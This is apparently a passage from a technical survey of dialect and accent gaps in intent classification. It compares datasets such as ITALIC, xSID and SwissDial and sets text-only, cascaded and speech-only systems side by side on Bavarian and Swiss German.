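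ITALIC's requests came from MASSIVE, a collection of written assistant requests in 51 languages. Volunteers read aloud requests that the website picked at random. *Speech Analysis of Language Varieties in Italy* (La Quatra, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024), co-written by three of ITALIC's creators, confirms that the recordings are in Standard Italian, not regional languages. A Sicilian and a Piedmontese volunteer may pronounce a request differently, but both use the prompt's words and grammar. By the definitions used for German, researchers can use ITALIC to test accents but not dialects.

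Read speech may not capture all of an accent, because people tend to speak more carefully when they read. Reading also removes features that Italians use in ordinary conversation. *Language Varieties of Italy* (2022) explains that most Italians speak a regional form of Standard Italian, which differs from place to place in grammar and intonation as well as sounds. For example, many southerners say "tengo" for "I have", but they will say the standard "ho" when they read a prompt that contains it.

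Local dialects are further from the standard, and speech technology has much more trouble with them. *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024) reports speech-to-text results for 223 Italian varieties, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a reference text. The median score was 32.7 for Tuscan varieties, on which Standard Italian is modelled, and 8.0 across all varieties. These results suggest that a test on read Standard Italian covers speech that is relatively easy to recognise, though a poor transcription doesn't always lead to a wrong intent.

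### Why ITALIC can't settle the question of accents

ITALIC has a region label for most speakers, which could be used to calculate intent classification (IC) accuracy for each region. Koudounas and colleagues don't do this in the original paper, but they mention "studying service quality of IC models over Italian regions" as a possible future use of the labels.

Such a study would be limited because each sentence in the dataset was recorded only once, as its creators acknowledge. If a Venetian's request to play a song fails and a Roman's request to set an alarm succeeds, the cause may be the accent, the individual speaker or the sentence. The sentence is the smaller problem because prompts were assigned at random. No region should systematically have harder ones, and the differences should mostly even out over hundreds of recordings.

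Differences between speakers don't even out in the same way. With 70 volunteers in 13 regions, the average region has only about five. Suppose that speakers' accuracy typically varies by 8 points around their regional average because of their microphones, speaking speed and voices. A comparison between two regions with five speakers each would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and recording more sentences from the same people would hardly reduce it. Even if accuracy typically varied by only 4 points, the margin would still be about 5.

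Koudounas and colleagues draw one conclusion about accents. In one of their divisions of the data, nearly all speakers appeared in both the training and the test data, while in another, the test speakers were new to the system. Three of their four speech-only models did better with the new speakers, and the best one identified 84.2% of intents correctly, compared with 83.4% when the speakers overlapped. They take this as a sign that the models can handle variation in speaking styles and accents.

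The evidence for this is limited. The test set in the second division has 1,441 recordings but only seven speakers, so at least six of the 13 regions have no speaker in it. The two test sets also contain different sentences and speakers, and a difference of less than one point could arise because one set is slightly easier. The result shows that the models don't depend on having heard a particular voice in training, but not whether they work equally well for people from different regions, such as Naples and Milan.

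### Later analyses of the same recordings

*Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group behind ITALIC, looks for kinds of recordings on which the group's models do badly. It describes speakers by "age, gender, and country of origin" and adds features of the recording, such as length and speaking rate. Country of origin is of little use for ITALIC because nearly all its speakers are native speakers of Italian. The paper's results tables give no accuracy for any Italian region.

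Before any attempt at improvement, average accuracy on ITALIC was 75.7%, and accuracy in the worst subgroup was 47.5 points lower. A program found that subgroup by searching many combinations of features, including the intent itself, so the difference should not be read as a gap between groups of speakers. In a related study of English home commands, *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2024), the two worst subgroups were defined by the commands rather than the speakers. One consisted of short commands about heating with no room named, and the other of brief commands to turn something down.

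Another paper, *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2025), uses ITALIC to test a way of choosing extra training data. Its main measures are the overall error rate and the error rates of the two to five worst subgroups. These subgroups also combine features of speakers with features of requests, so their error rates don't isolate a regional gap.

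Anyone could analyse ITALIC by region, because its public version includes region labels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ITALIC* (2023) suggests using the region column to train programs that identify accents. But the column gives the region that each volunteer named as their origin. Someone who moved from Palermo to Milan at three may sound Milanese and still be listed under Sicily. Such mismatches would make two regions look more alike than they are.

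### Other intent datasets

Most other public datasets have the same limitation. They were built to offer more languages, intents or recordings, and usually treat each language as one variety.

| Dataset | Language or variety | Speakers | Form | Can it compare a standard with a dialect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snips (2018) | English | 69 in the English audio | Speech and text | No |
| Fluent Speech Commands (2019) | English | 97 | Speech and text | No |
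| SLURP (2020) | English | 177 | Read speech and text | No, only native with non-native speakers, and many have no label |
| Skit-S2I (2022) | Indian English | Indian speakers | Speech | No, it has no second variety |
| Speech-MASSIVE (2024) | 12 languages | Native speakers | Read speech and text | No, each language has one variety |
| WolBanking77 (2025) | Wolof | 31 recording sessions | Read speech and text | No, although it records speakers' regions |

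Fluent Speech Commands avoids one weakness of ITALIC by letting testers compare many people saying the same sentence. It has an average of 121 recordings per sentence, according to Bastianelli and colleagues. But the 3,793 recordings in its official test set come from only ten speakers, so one person with a poor microphone can change the result for a whole group.

*WolBanking77* (Kandji, Precioso and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a study of regional accents. It describes requests in Wolof, which about 90% of people in Senegal speak. The written part has 9,791 sentences and 77 intents. The spoken part has 3,204 recordings of 263 sentences, about 12 per sentence. The team looked for varied accents and noted each speaker's native language and region of origin, but the main results are averages over all speakers.

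Its speech recognition test may also be too easy to reveal differences. After training on these recordings, the best recogniser had a word error rate of 0.59%. The recordings contain only 272 different words, and unless the team kept each sentence out of either the training set or the test set, the recogniser was trained on the test sentences as spoken by other people. A recogniser that makes so few errors can't make many more for one group than for another. It might still fail on new sentences from speakers with less common accents.

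A few datasets are suitable for comparing dialects. xSID has written requests in standard languages and dialects, and xSID-audio adds recordings. SwissDial pairs Swiss German with Standard German, and the Sonos voice-command dataset labels American speakers by dialect region.

### How a dataset can hide a gap

A dataset can include dialect speakers and still make a system look fairer than it is. This can happen at any stage, from recruiting speakers to reporting results.

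How speakers are recruited determines who is in the data. Kandji and colleagues want to help people who can't read, 42% of adults in Senegal, to use banking services. Their speakers were students at the university in Dakar who read sentences from a tablet, so nobody from the group that most needs the assistant could have taken part. Online recruitment is less restrictive, but it still favours people who are comfortable with written instructions. Gerz and colleagues say they chose their languages partly by how many participants were available on the recruitment sites.

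Data availability limits research on other tasks too. Kantharuban and colleagues tested translation and speech recognition on dozens of dialects, chosen largely because data existed for them. The best predictor of good performance was similarity to a well-supported variety. For multilingual recognisers, the correlation between a dialect's similarity in vocabulary to that variety and the relative increase in WER was −0.70. Dialects with usable data may well be closer to the standard than those without, in which case the published gaps are underestimates.

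Prompts affect what speakers say. Speakers who read a prompt aloud can't use their own dialect vocabulary or grammar, because every word is fixed. In SLURP, online workers wrote down how they would ask for something, and other people later read those requests aloud. The method in MInDS-14 is better because speakers make up their own requests, but the three examples they see first may steer them towards the same standard phrases. Someone who would ask a relative in dialect to "put the heating up" may copy the more formal wording of an example.

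Reading prompts aloud can also create a gap that wouldn't exist in everyday use. A person who seldom reads the standard variety aloud may hesitate or stumble, and the system may then fail for that reason rather than because of the accent. Letting people speak freely avoids this but makes their requests harder to compare.

Checking the recordings can remove the cases that a fairness test needs. For ITALIC, at least two people checked each recording and rejected it if they couldn't understand the request or if it didn't match the prompt. Volunteers re-recorded the rejected requests until every recording passed. For SLURP, Bastianelli and colleagues used a speech recogniser for part of the checking and discarded recordings that it couldn't match to the prompt, although they point out that a high error rate may just mean that a recording is hard to recognise.

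Discarding unintelligible recordings could hide much of a dialect gap. In an invented example, a classifier gets 90% of standard requests and 80% of dialect requests right. Reviewers discard 2% of the standard recordings and 10% of the dialect ones as unintelligible, and the classifier would have failed on all of these. Its accuracy on the remaining recordings is 91.8% for the standard variety and 88.9% for the dialect, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to about three even though the classifier is unchanged.

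The effect on ITALIC is probably smaller, because all the reviewers were native speakers, who should have little trouble understanding a regional accent when they can also read the sentence. But Koudounas and colleagues don't report how many recordings from each region were rejected. Publishing the rejected recordings, with the reason for each rejection, would let others check. Some rejections are clearly right, such as those of empty files, which can't be used to study accents.

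A gap can't be calculated if speakers aren't labelled, even when the data includes the relevant dialects and accents. In SLURP, 25.5% of the participants are native speakers of English, 44% are not, and the status of the other 30.5% is unknown. If people with strong accents were less willing to say whether they were native speakers, a comparison of the labelled groups would be misleading. Labels can also be too broad, such as "British" in MInDS-14, or describe something other than speech, such as region of origin in ITALIC.

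Finally, a single average can hide a large gap when the affected group is small. If 5% of requests come from dialect speakers and a system gets 75% of those right, compared with 96% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 95%. In *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues describe a recogniser that had a WER of 6% overall on English audiobooks, but 17% on short recordings of women speaking fast. They could find this group because the recordings were labelled for gender, length and speaking rate. Finding a gap for dialect speakers in the same way requires a dialect label, which most intent datasets don't have.

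## Testing intent classifiers on written dialect

Few datasets contain dialect requests, so researchers usually take requests that already have intent labels and translate them into a dialect. This takes little work because one person can translate several hundred requests in a few weeks, nobody has to record anything, and each translation keeps the label of the original.

### Building a dialect test by translation

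xSID, a collection of written requests in more than a dozen languages and dialects, began with English. Its creators picked 300 requests for development (comparing versions of a system while building it) and 500 for the final test. Translators then put all 800 into the other languages. The collection covers 16 intents and comes with about 44,000 more English requests for training. Besides Standard German, it has versions in the dialects of South Tyrol, Upper Bavaria and Bern. Krückl, Blaschke and Plank (2025), in *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks*, added a version in the Bavarian of Munich, which one of them speaks natively.

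The dialect translators all worked from the English, without looking at the Standard German version. Someone who starts from a Standard German sentence may keep its verb and word order and change only the spelling, which would make the dialect look easier to classify than it is.

The organisers of a 2024 competition on Arabic banking requests took that risk for some dialects. *AraFinNLP 2024* (Malaysha, El-Haj and colleagues, 2024) reports that one linguist per dialect translated requests from Modern Standard Arabic, the written standard of the Arab world, into Saudi and Tunisian Arabic. For Moroccan Arabic, seven native speakers corrected a draft produced by GPT-4 and a translation model from Meta. They edited about 67% of the sentences, leaving roughly a third of the Moroccan test as unchanged machine output.

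Researchers can also let speakers make up their own requests, as Gerz and colleagues did for MInDS-14, but these requests have no counterpart in the standard variety unless someone translates them.

### Results for Bavarian and Swiss German

Krückl and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on xSID's English training data and tested them on each German version. None of the encoders had seen a labelled request in any kind of German, so this isn't quite standard-to-dialect transfer, but the dialect gap works the same way. These are the intent accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

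| Encoder | Standard German | South Tyrol | Upper Bavaria | Munich | Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 97.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 64.6 | 57.5 |
| XLM-R | 88.9 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 55.5 | 47.1 |
| GBERT | 82.9 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 63.9 |
| mBERT | 74.8 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 48.7 |

Every encoder does worse on every dialect than on Standard German. Even the smallest gap, 9 points, is larger than chance would explain in a test of 500 requests. For mDeBERTa, the gap is about 20 points for South Tyrol and Upper Bavaria, 33 for Munich and 40 for Bern. The model gets about one request in 50 wrong in Standard German and more than one in three in Munich Bavarian.

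Exact match is much lower. mDeBERTa gets the intent and every detail right in 66.1% of Standard German requests, 12% to 17% of Bavarian requests, depending on the version, and 5.3% of Bernese requests.

The table also shows why a test in the standard variety is a poor way to choose an encoder for dialect speakers. GBERT, pretrained only on Standard German, scores 15 points lower than mDeBERTa on Standard German but higher on the Munich and Bern versions.

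### How much depends on the translator

The Munich and Upper Bavarian versions are both in Central Bavarian dialects, and their wording is more similar than that of any other pair Krückl and colleagues compared. Yet mDeBERTa scores 13 points lower on the Munich version than on the Upper Bavarian one. It scores almost the same on the Upper Bavarian and South Tyrolean versions, although South Tyrolean belongs to a different branch of Bavarian. The low Munich score is more likely due to how the translator writes than to the Munich dialect.

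Capitalisation is one possible explanation for the lower scores on the Munich version. German capitalises all nouns, but the Munich translator wrote mostly in lower case. Krückl and colleagues suspect that this makes the words look even less like the German words in the encoder's pretraining data. If so, some encoders are much more sensitive to it than others, since the Munich version scores 13 points below the Upper Bavarian one with mDeBERTa and XLM-R, 4 points below with mBERT and only 1 point below with GBERT. Lower-casing the Upper Bavarian version and repeating the test would show how much capitals matter.

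Word choice differs as well. For "Delete all alarms", the translators wrote three different sentences, and the best classifier in the study gave each one a different intent:

| Version | Translation | Literal meaning | Predicted intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Bavaria | Lösch olle Wegga | Delete all alarms | Cancel alarm (correct) |
| Munich | streich olle wecka | Remove all alarms | Add to playlist |
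| South Tyrol | tua olle Wecker weck | Do all alarms away | Set alarm |

When each dialect has only one translator, a tester can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the translator's own habits. The Norwegian extension of xSID reduces this problem by including several translations from each dialect area. *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?* (Blaschke, Körner and Plank, 2025) describes its ten dialect translations: two from northern Norway, three from Trøndelag in the middle of the country and five from the west. An average over the five western translations depends much less on one person's spelling.

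Splitting translations of the same request between training and validation data can inflate validation scores. Blaschke and colleagues trained classifiers on 90% of the Norwegian development requests and validated them on the other 10%, but did not keep all the translations of a request together. A classifier could therefore be validated on a translation of a request it had trained on. mDeBERTa scored 99.4% on the validation data but 93.4% on the test set. The training set was also small and lacked one of the test intents, so the overlap may not explain the whole drop.

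### Translated requests and natural ones

People may phrase a request differently when they translate it than when they make it themselves. To find out whether this matters, Krückl and colleagues tested mDeBERTa on two more sets in Upper Bavarian dialects, both from a 2024 study by Winkler and colleagues. For one set, Bavarian speakers invented requests to match xSID's intents. For the other, the person who had translated xSID into Upper Bavarian translated requests from MASSIVE, which is also the source of ITALIC's sentences.

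Intent accuracy was 77.7% on xSID, 60.8% on the invented requests and 55.2% on MASSIVE. xSID probably scored highest because its test requests come from the same two English collections as its training data, so their content resembles what the classifier was trained on, even in Bavarian. Translation is a weaker explanation for the 17-point gap between xSID and the invented requests, because the same person also translated the MASSIVE requests, which had the lowest score.

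Krückl and colleagues give no Standard German scores for the two extra sets, so we don't know how much of the drop is due to dialect. If the classifier also fell to 80% on a Standard German translation of the invented requests, the dialect gap would be 19 points, about the same as on xSID. But the results on the invented requests do show that 77.7% overestimates how often this classifier would understand Bavarians who choose their own words.

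### Smaller gaps in Norwegian, uncertain ones in Arabic

Intent classifiers lose much less accuracy on Norwegian dialects. Blaschke and colleagues took part in a 2025 shared task, a competition in which all teams get the same data and the organisers score their systems on a hidden test. One of their classifiers, which used ScandiBERT (an encoder for Scandinavian languages) and English training requests, identified 96.3% of intents in Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards. It scored 95.6% on western dialects, 94.0% on Trøndelag dialects and 93.3% on northern dialects, which is 0.7 to 3 points lower.

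The dialect gap is also smaller in Norwegian than in German with mDeBERTa, so ScandiBERT isn't the reason for the difference. With English training data, mDeBERTa averaged 92.4% accuracy over all 11 Norwegian versions. Even if it got every Bokmål request right, it would average 91.6% on the ten dialect versions, so its gap can be at most 8.4 points. Its average gap over the three Bavarian versions is 24 points. The Norwegian and Bavarian requests are translations of the same English sentences, so their content can't explain the difference either.

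The Arabic competition had 77 banking intents and training requests in Standard Arabic and Palestinian Arabic only. The development data contained the same two varieties, but the test added Moroccan, Saudi and Tunisian. All six teams that submitted results for both did much worse on the test. The AlexUNLP24 team fell from 96.1% to 87.6%, and a team called SMASH from 96.4% to 78.7%. (These are micro-F1 scores, which equal accuracy when each request has exactly one label.)

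Malaysha and colleagues don't give scores by dialect, but we can estimate them. The two familiar varieties make up 46.7% of the test. If AlexUNLP24's system scored 96.1% on these, as it did in development, it must have got about 80% of the unfamiliar dialects right to reach its overall score of 87.6% (0.467 × 96.1 + 0.533 × 80 ≈ 87.6). The same calculation for SMASH gives 63%. The estimated drop for unfamiliar dialects is therefore 16 points for AlexUNLP24 and 33 for SMASH. Both drops are probably overestimated, because the teams had tuned their systems on the development data and may have done worse on new requests even in the familiar varieties.

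One of the familiar varieties is itself a dialect, so this drop isn't a dialect gap in the usual sense. In *SMASH at AraFinNLP2024*, Al Hariri and Abu Farha (2024) report a score of 94.7% on the Palestinian development requests alone. A classifier can evidently handle a dialect very well if it is trained on thousands of labelled requests in that dialect.

### Distance from the standard

Blaschke and colleagues suspect that the Norwegian gaps are small because the dialects, as written, differ less from the standard and from each other than German dialects do. They don't measure these differences, but Krückl and colleagues do for German. Their similarity score is roughly 1 minus the WER of one version against the other. The Bavarian question about the weather has a WER of 75% against "Ist es heute kalt?", so it scores 0.25.

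Average similarity to Standard German is 0.33 for South Tyrol, 0.27 for Upper Bavaria, 0.20 for Munich and 0.14 for Bern. Accuracy follows the same order for all four encoders. Four dialects are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits Kantharuban and colleagues' results for translation and speech recognition.

However, the measure counts a word as different whether the translator spelled it as it sounds, replaced it with another word or moved it. Each kind of change has to be tested separately to find out which makes classification worse.

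### Changing only the grammar

In *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024) wrote 18 rules that rewrite Standard German requests with grammatical constructions from dialects and colloquial German, while keeping the standard spelling of nearly all the words. One rule puts an article before a person's name, another puts the family name first ("Kafka Franz"), and a third changes a command like "räum auf" ("tidy up") to "tu aufräumen" (literally "do tidy up"). Two native speakers rated the fluency of 200 of the altered sentences, giving averages of 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5.

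Artemova and colleagues then took six encoders fine-tuned on English and tested them on altered versions of four datasets. Applying one rule at a time lowered intent accuracy by 0.33 points on average. Applying all 18 rules together lowered it by 4.6 points, from an average of 76.4%. Training on German requests instead of English ones made almost no difference to the drop in accuracy.

The score for details fell far more, by 21.6 points. That makes sense, because a classifier can often tell the intent from a word or two wherever they appear, but to extract a detail it has to find where the detail begins and ends. The systems often treated one person's name as two when it was written "Merkel Angela" instead of "Angela Merkel". Training on German cut the loss to 6.3 points.

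The rules also differ in how much they hurt intent classification. On MASSIVE, swapping first and last names was the change most likely to produce a wrong intent. Rewriting commands with "tu" did more harm than dropping the final "e" from verbs ("ich hab" for "ich habe"), although the two rules affected about the same number of requests. Artemova and colleagues think this may be because "tu" moves the main verb from the start of the sentence to the end.

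Applying all 18 rules together lowers mDeBERTa's score on xSID by 3.1 points, while the real Bavarian translations lower it by 20 to 33, so grammar is probably a small part of the gap. We can't simply subtract one figure from the other, because the rules leave out many features of Bavarian and include a combination of features that no single dialect has. Unusual word order may also do more harm when the words themselves are hard to recognise.

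### Spelling and subword pieces

Most of the remaining gap must come from spelling and vocabulary. A worked example shows what spelling can do. Suppose a tokeniser's stock includes the pieces "Lösch", "alle", "Wecker", "Weg", "ol", "le", "ga" and "e", and it always cuts off the longest piece that fits the start of what remains of a word. (The stock is invented, and a real tokeniser may cut these words differently.)

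| | "Delete" | "all" | "alarms" | Words split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German: Lösche alle Wecker | Lösch + e | alle | Wecker | 1 of 3 |
| Upper Bavarian: Lösch olle Wegga | Lösch | ol + le | Weg + ga | 2 of 3 |

The Bavarian request has five pieces and the Standard German one has four, but they share only "Lösch". The Bavarian request has "Weg" in place of the piece for "alarm". "Weg" means "way" in German and suggests a request for directions. The classifier can still use "Lösch" to narrow the choice, since people mostly delete alarms and reminders. Munich's "streich" doesn't provide even this clue if the training data never uses that verb for deleting.

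The last column gives the share of words that the tokeniser splits, a measure Blaschke and colleagues used in their Norwegian experiments. They trained classifiers on standard Norwegian with varying amounts of artificial misspelling, which changed this share in the training data. The classifiers tended to do better when the share in the training data was closer to the share in the dialect requests. On the test data, the correlation between the difference in shares and intent accuracy was −0.82 for NorBERT, −0.66 for ScandiBERT and −0.38 for mDeBERTa.

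This is moderate evidence that splitting matters. Each correlation is based on only 12 training runs, and the one for mDeBERTa could easily be due to chance. Misspelled training data may also help by teaching the classifier not to rely on any single word.

None of these studies isolates the effect of vocabulary. Doing so would require a version of the requests that uses dialect words but keeps standard spelling and grammar, which a translator could produce from xSID fairly quickly.

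### Dialect text in pretraining

Of the four encoders Krückl and colleagues tested, mBERT has the smallest average gap on the three Bavarian versions, 10.5 points. It is the only one with Bavarian in its pretraining text, from the Bavarian Wikipedia, which should in theory help. But mBERT also performs worst on Standard German, so its score had less room to fall.

Including the Bavarian Wikipedia in mBERT's pretraining text seems to have made little difference to its performance on Bavarian, perhaps because that Wikipedia is tiny compared with the rest of the text. If it had helped with Bavarian specifically, the gap between mBERT's scores on Bavarian and on Bernese, a Swiss German dialect, should be larger than the gap for models that weren't pretrained on Bavarian. mBERT scores 16 points lower on Bernese than on Bavarian, but mDeBERTa and XLM-R, which had no Bavarian in their pretraining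 text, score 16 and 18 points lower.

The Arabic results are similarly weak. Al Hariri and Abu Farha fine-tuned encoders directly on all 77 intents. The two that did best on Palestinian requests, QARiB and MARBERT, had been pretrained on large numbers of tweets, where dialect is common. Both scored 92.7%, but a version of AraBERT pretrained on Wikipedia and news scored 92.1%. Every encoder was fine-tuned on thousands of Palestinian requests, which may have made up for most of the dialect missing from AraBERT's pretraining.

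### When a spoken assistant receives dialect text

Many assistants and bank chatbots accept typed requests, so tests on written dialect are directly relevant to them. People write in both German and Arabic dialects. Al Hariri and Abu Farha describe this as a recent development for Arabic.

A speech recogniser that writes words roughly as they sound can also pass dialect spellings to the classifier, as in "steimeerinnerung". The classifier then has much the same problem as with a Bavarian who spells phonetically, plus recognition errors.

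The text of real requests provides some evidence of a gap. In *Towards Equitable Natural Language Understanding Systems for Dialectal Cohorts* (2024), Abboud and Oz, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, studied 1.3 million German and 144,000 Arabic requests to a commercial voice assistant. They had no record of which users spoke dialect, so they trained a program to recognise it from the wording. The error rate, which covers both intents and details, was 20.6% higher for the German requests the program classed as dialect than for the standard ones, and 14.5% higher for the Arabic ones. These differences are relative, so if 10% of the standard German requests went wrong, about 12% of the dialect ones would.

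In tests, the German sorting program mislabelled about one sentence in ten and the Arabic one about one in four, which makes the dialect and standard groups look more alike than they are. The German program had also learned dialect only from Swiss German, so it may have missed requests in Bavarian. But it may also have classed some garbled requests as dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. The Arabic result also depends on the averaging method. When every subject area, such as music or weather, counts equally, the dialect requests have a 14.5% lower error rate than the standard ones.

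Written dialect is a less realistic test for an assistant whose recogniser turns Bavarian into Standard German, although the transcript may keep dialect word order or an article before a name. Artemova and colleagues' altered requests use standard spelling, so they are closer to this input than xSID's Bavarian is, and they lower intent accuracy by only a few points. However, they contain no recognition errors, and a transcript like "Zwerg-Olewecke" can impair classification more than any of the 18 rules. Measuring the effect of such errors requires recordings of the same requests, which Blaschke, Winkler and Plank used in their 2026 comparison.

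## Testing the same requests in standard and dialect, as text and as speech

To find where a dialect gap arises, researchers need the same requests in the standard language and the dialect, with each version both written and recorded. Blaschke and colleagues knew of no such dataset for any language, so they made one for Standard German and Bavarian and used it to compare text-only, cascaded and speech-only systems.

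### How the comparison works

The xSID-audio dataset adds recordings to the written xSID requests in Standard German and Upper Bavarian. A woman in her twenties, a native speaker of both, read all 800 requests aloud in each variety, in the same quiet room with the same microphone. Her voice and the recording conditions therefore can't explain a difference between the two sets of recordings. She had also translated the requests into Bavarian, so the written and spoken versions have the same words.

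The training requests came from the German part of MASSIVE and its spoken counterpart, Speech-MASSIVE. These collections use a different list of intents from xSID, so Blaschke and colleagues matched the two lists and kept the ten intents with enough examples. That left 2,468 requests for training, each in writing and as a recording, and 412 from xSID for testing. None of the training requests were in Bavarian, so the experiment tests transfer from standard German to dialect. All text was in lower case, so capitalization, which may have affected the results for the Munich translation, could not affect these results.

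The text-only systems were four text encoders fine-tuned on the written requests. For the cascaded systems, nine speech recognisers transcribed the recordings and the same four classifiers classified the transcripts, giving 36 combinations. The speech-only systems were nine speech encoders fine-tuned on the recordings. Six had already learned to transcribe speech, and the other three had learned only from recordings without transcripts. Blaschke and colleagues trained every classifier three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

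### Results for Bavarian requests

These are the main intent accuracies on the 412 requests, in percent:

| System | Standard German | Bavarian | Dialect gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, average of 4 | 81.8 | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| Cascaded, average of 36 | 77.1 | 52.5 | 24.6 |
| Speech-only, average of 9 | 70.6 | 60.8 | 9.8 |
| Text-only, mBERT | 83.5 | 65.0 | 18.5 |
| Cascaded, Whisper large-v3, average over 4 text classifiers | 80.8 | 61.4 | 19.4 |
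| Cascaded, Whisper large-v3-turbo and mBERT | 83.3 | 69.6 | 13.7 |
| Speech-only, Whisper large-v3 | 82.7 | 72.5 | 10.2 |
| Speech-only, mHuBERT | 59.7 | 53.6 | 6.1 |

Every system does worse in Bavarian than in Standard German, but the speech-only systems decline much less than the others. On average, they are 11 points behind the text-only systems on Standard German but 2 points ahead on Bavarian. The cascaded systems drop from second place to last.

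The averages mix strong and weak models, so comparing one model in two roles is fairer. When Whisper large-v3 is the recogniser in a cascade, average accuracy is 80.8% on Standard German and 61.4% on Bavarian. When its encoder classifies the recordings directly, the figures are 82.7% and 72.5%. A developer who tested only in Standard German would see a difference of about two points and might choose whichever design was cheaper, without learning that the cascade gets about 11 more of every 100 Bavarian requests wrong than the speech-only system.

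Six models are tested both as speech-only classifiers and as part of cascades. On Bavarian, each scores 5.6 to 17.9 points higher as a speech-only classifier than its cascades do on average. On Standard German, the two scores differ by at most 2.3 points, except for the smallest model, Whisper tiny, which does much worse as a speech-only classifier.

Blaschke and colleagues conclude that speech-only systems outperform cascades on Bavarian "across the board". Their detailed results support a weaker claim, because the size of the advantage depends heavily on the text classifier. With mBERT, the best of the four classifiers on Bavarian, the speech-only systems' average advantage is only 2.5 points, and two of the six cascades beat their speech-only counterparts. The best cascade, which combines mBERT with a faster version of Whisper large-v3, reaches 69.6%, only 3 points below the best speech-only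 system. With mDeBERTa, every speech-only system beats its cascade counterpart by at least 15 points.

### Small gaps and weak systems

The smallest dialect gap in the study, 6.1 points, belongs to mHuBERT, one of the speech encoders not trained to transcribe. The gap is small because mHuBERT is also poor at Standard German. Its accuracy on Bavarian requests is 53.6%, 19 points lower than Whisper large-v3's. A developer who chose the speech-only system with the smallest gap would get the second-least accurate of the nine such systems for Bavarian.

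Another encoder, XLS-R, is more accurate on both Standard German and Bavarian after further training to transcribe Standard German, but the gap between them is wider. The original version scores 62.1% on Standard German and 54.3% on Bavarian, a gap of about 8 points. The further-trained version scores 76.1% and 66.0%, a gap of about 10 points.

The gap also depends on how easy the test is in the standard variety. Blaschke and colleagues also tested the text-only systems on 361 MASSIVE requests, which exist in written Bavarian but not as Bavarian recordings. Average accuracy was 93.1% on Standard German and 59.7% on Bavarian, a gap of 33 points compared with 23 on xSID. Bavarian accuracy was almost the same on both tests, so the gap was wider on MASSIVE almost entirely because Standard German accuracy was higher.

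Standard German scores higher on MASSIVE than on xSID because the training requests also come from MASSIVE. The mix of intents in xSID is different. Requests to play music make up 37% of the training data but only 9% of the xSID test. Restaurant bookings and additions to a playlist make up 19% of the xSID test, but the training data has fewer than 25 examples of each. This mismatch must also cause some of the errors on Bavarian requests, and those errors would happen in any variety.

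### Why the ranking changes

When a recogniser transcribes "Is es heid koid?" as "Ist es halt keut?", it loses both words that indicate that the question is about the weather. Only "ist es" ("is it") still matches the Standard German question, and those words could begin almost any yes-or-no question.

The classifier may still choose the right intent, since users usually phrase most of the other intents as commands, but it would have little evidence to use. It might have done at least as well with the typed Bavarian question, because "keut" is as obscure to a text encoder as "koid", and "halt" is a familiar word with an unrelated meaning. A cascade can therefore do worse than a text-only system on the same dialect request.

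If the recogniser had written "Ist es heute kalt?", the classifier would have received a Standard German question, and the cascade would have done better than the text-only system. Cascade results therefore vary widely on Bavarian, from 30.3% for the worst combination to 69.6% for the best, compared with 62.3% to 85.2% on Standard German.

A speech-only system doesn't transcribe the audio, so it may preserve the resemblance to "kalt" that is lost when a recogniser writes "keut".

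On Standard German this matters less, because a good recogniser usually writes the right words. The text classifiers then benefit because their encoders have learned from huge amounts of text which words have related meanings. A speech encoder that has never learned to transcribe must learn to link sounds to intents from 2,468 recordings. On Standard German, the three encoders of this kind average 62.6%, compared with 74.7% for the six that had learned to transcribe.

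### How recognisers normalise Swiss German

For a second test, Blaschke and colleagues used SwissDial, a collection of sentences in eight Swiss German dialects. Dogan-Schönberger, Mäder and Hofmann built it mainly for speech synthesis and describe it in *SwissDial* (2021). They took Standard German sentences from news articles, Wikipedia and other websites, and hired one person per dialect to translate them and read the translations aloud. The translators could skip any sentence that would sound artificial in dialect.

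The task was to assign sentences to ten topics, such as sport or Swiss politics. Blaschke and colleagues trained the classifiers on about 1,500 Standard German sentences and tested them on 396 others that exist in all eight dialects. SwissDial has no Standard German recordings, so they couldn't train a speech-only system.

Even on written Standard German, average accuracy was only 54.0%, partly because each sentence was labeled with the topic of its article. A sentence from a football match report, for example, may mention only the weather or ticket prices.

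Accuracy fell to 43.7% on written Swiss German. The cascades were much less or much more accurate, depending on the recogniser. This table compares the Swiss German cascades with the Bavarian ones. All figures are percentages, and WER is measured against the Standard German text.

| Input to the text classifier | Swiss German: WER | Swiss German: topic accuracy | Bavarian: WER | Bavarian: intent accuracy |
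|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dialect | – | 43.7 | – | 58.8 |
| Transcript by XLS-R 300M | 83.0 | 32.1 | 86.3 | 48.1 |
| Transcript by Whisper tiny | 85.7 | 35.6 | 87.4 | 41.9 |
| Transcript by Whisper base | 64.9 | 42.2 | 85.1 | 46.5 |
| Transcript by Whisper small | 42.9 | 49.2 | 75.6 | 57.4 |
| Transcript by Whisper medium | 29.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 | 57.0 |
| Transcript by Whisper large-v3 | 24.1 | 52.7 | 67.1 | 61.4 |
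| Written Standard German | – | 54.0 | – | 81.8 |

Whisper large-v3 closes most of the Swiss German gap. It transcribes Swiss German speech into something close to Standard German, with a word error rate of 24.1% against the Standard German sentences but 75.0% against the Swiss German ones. Classifiers given these transcripts reach 52.7% accuracy, only 1.3 points below their accuracy on the original Standard German text.

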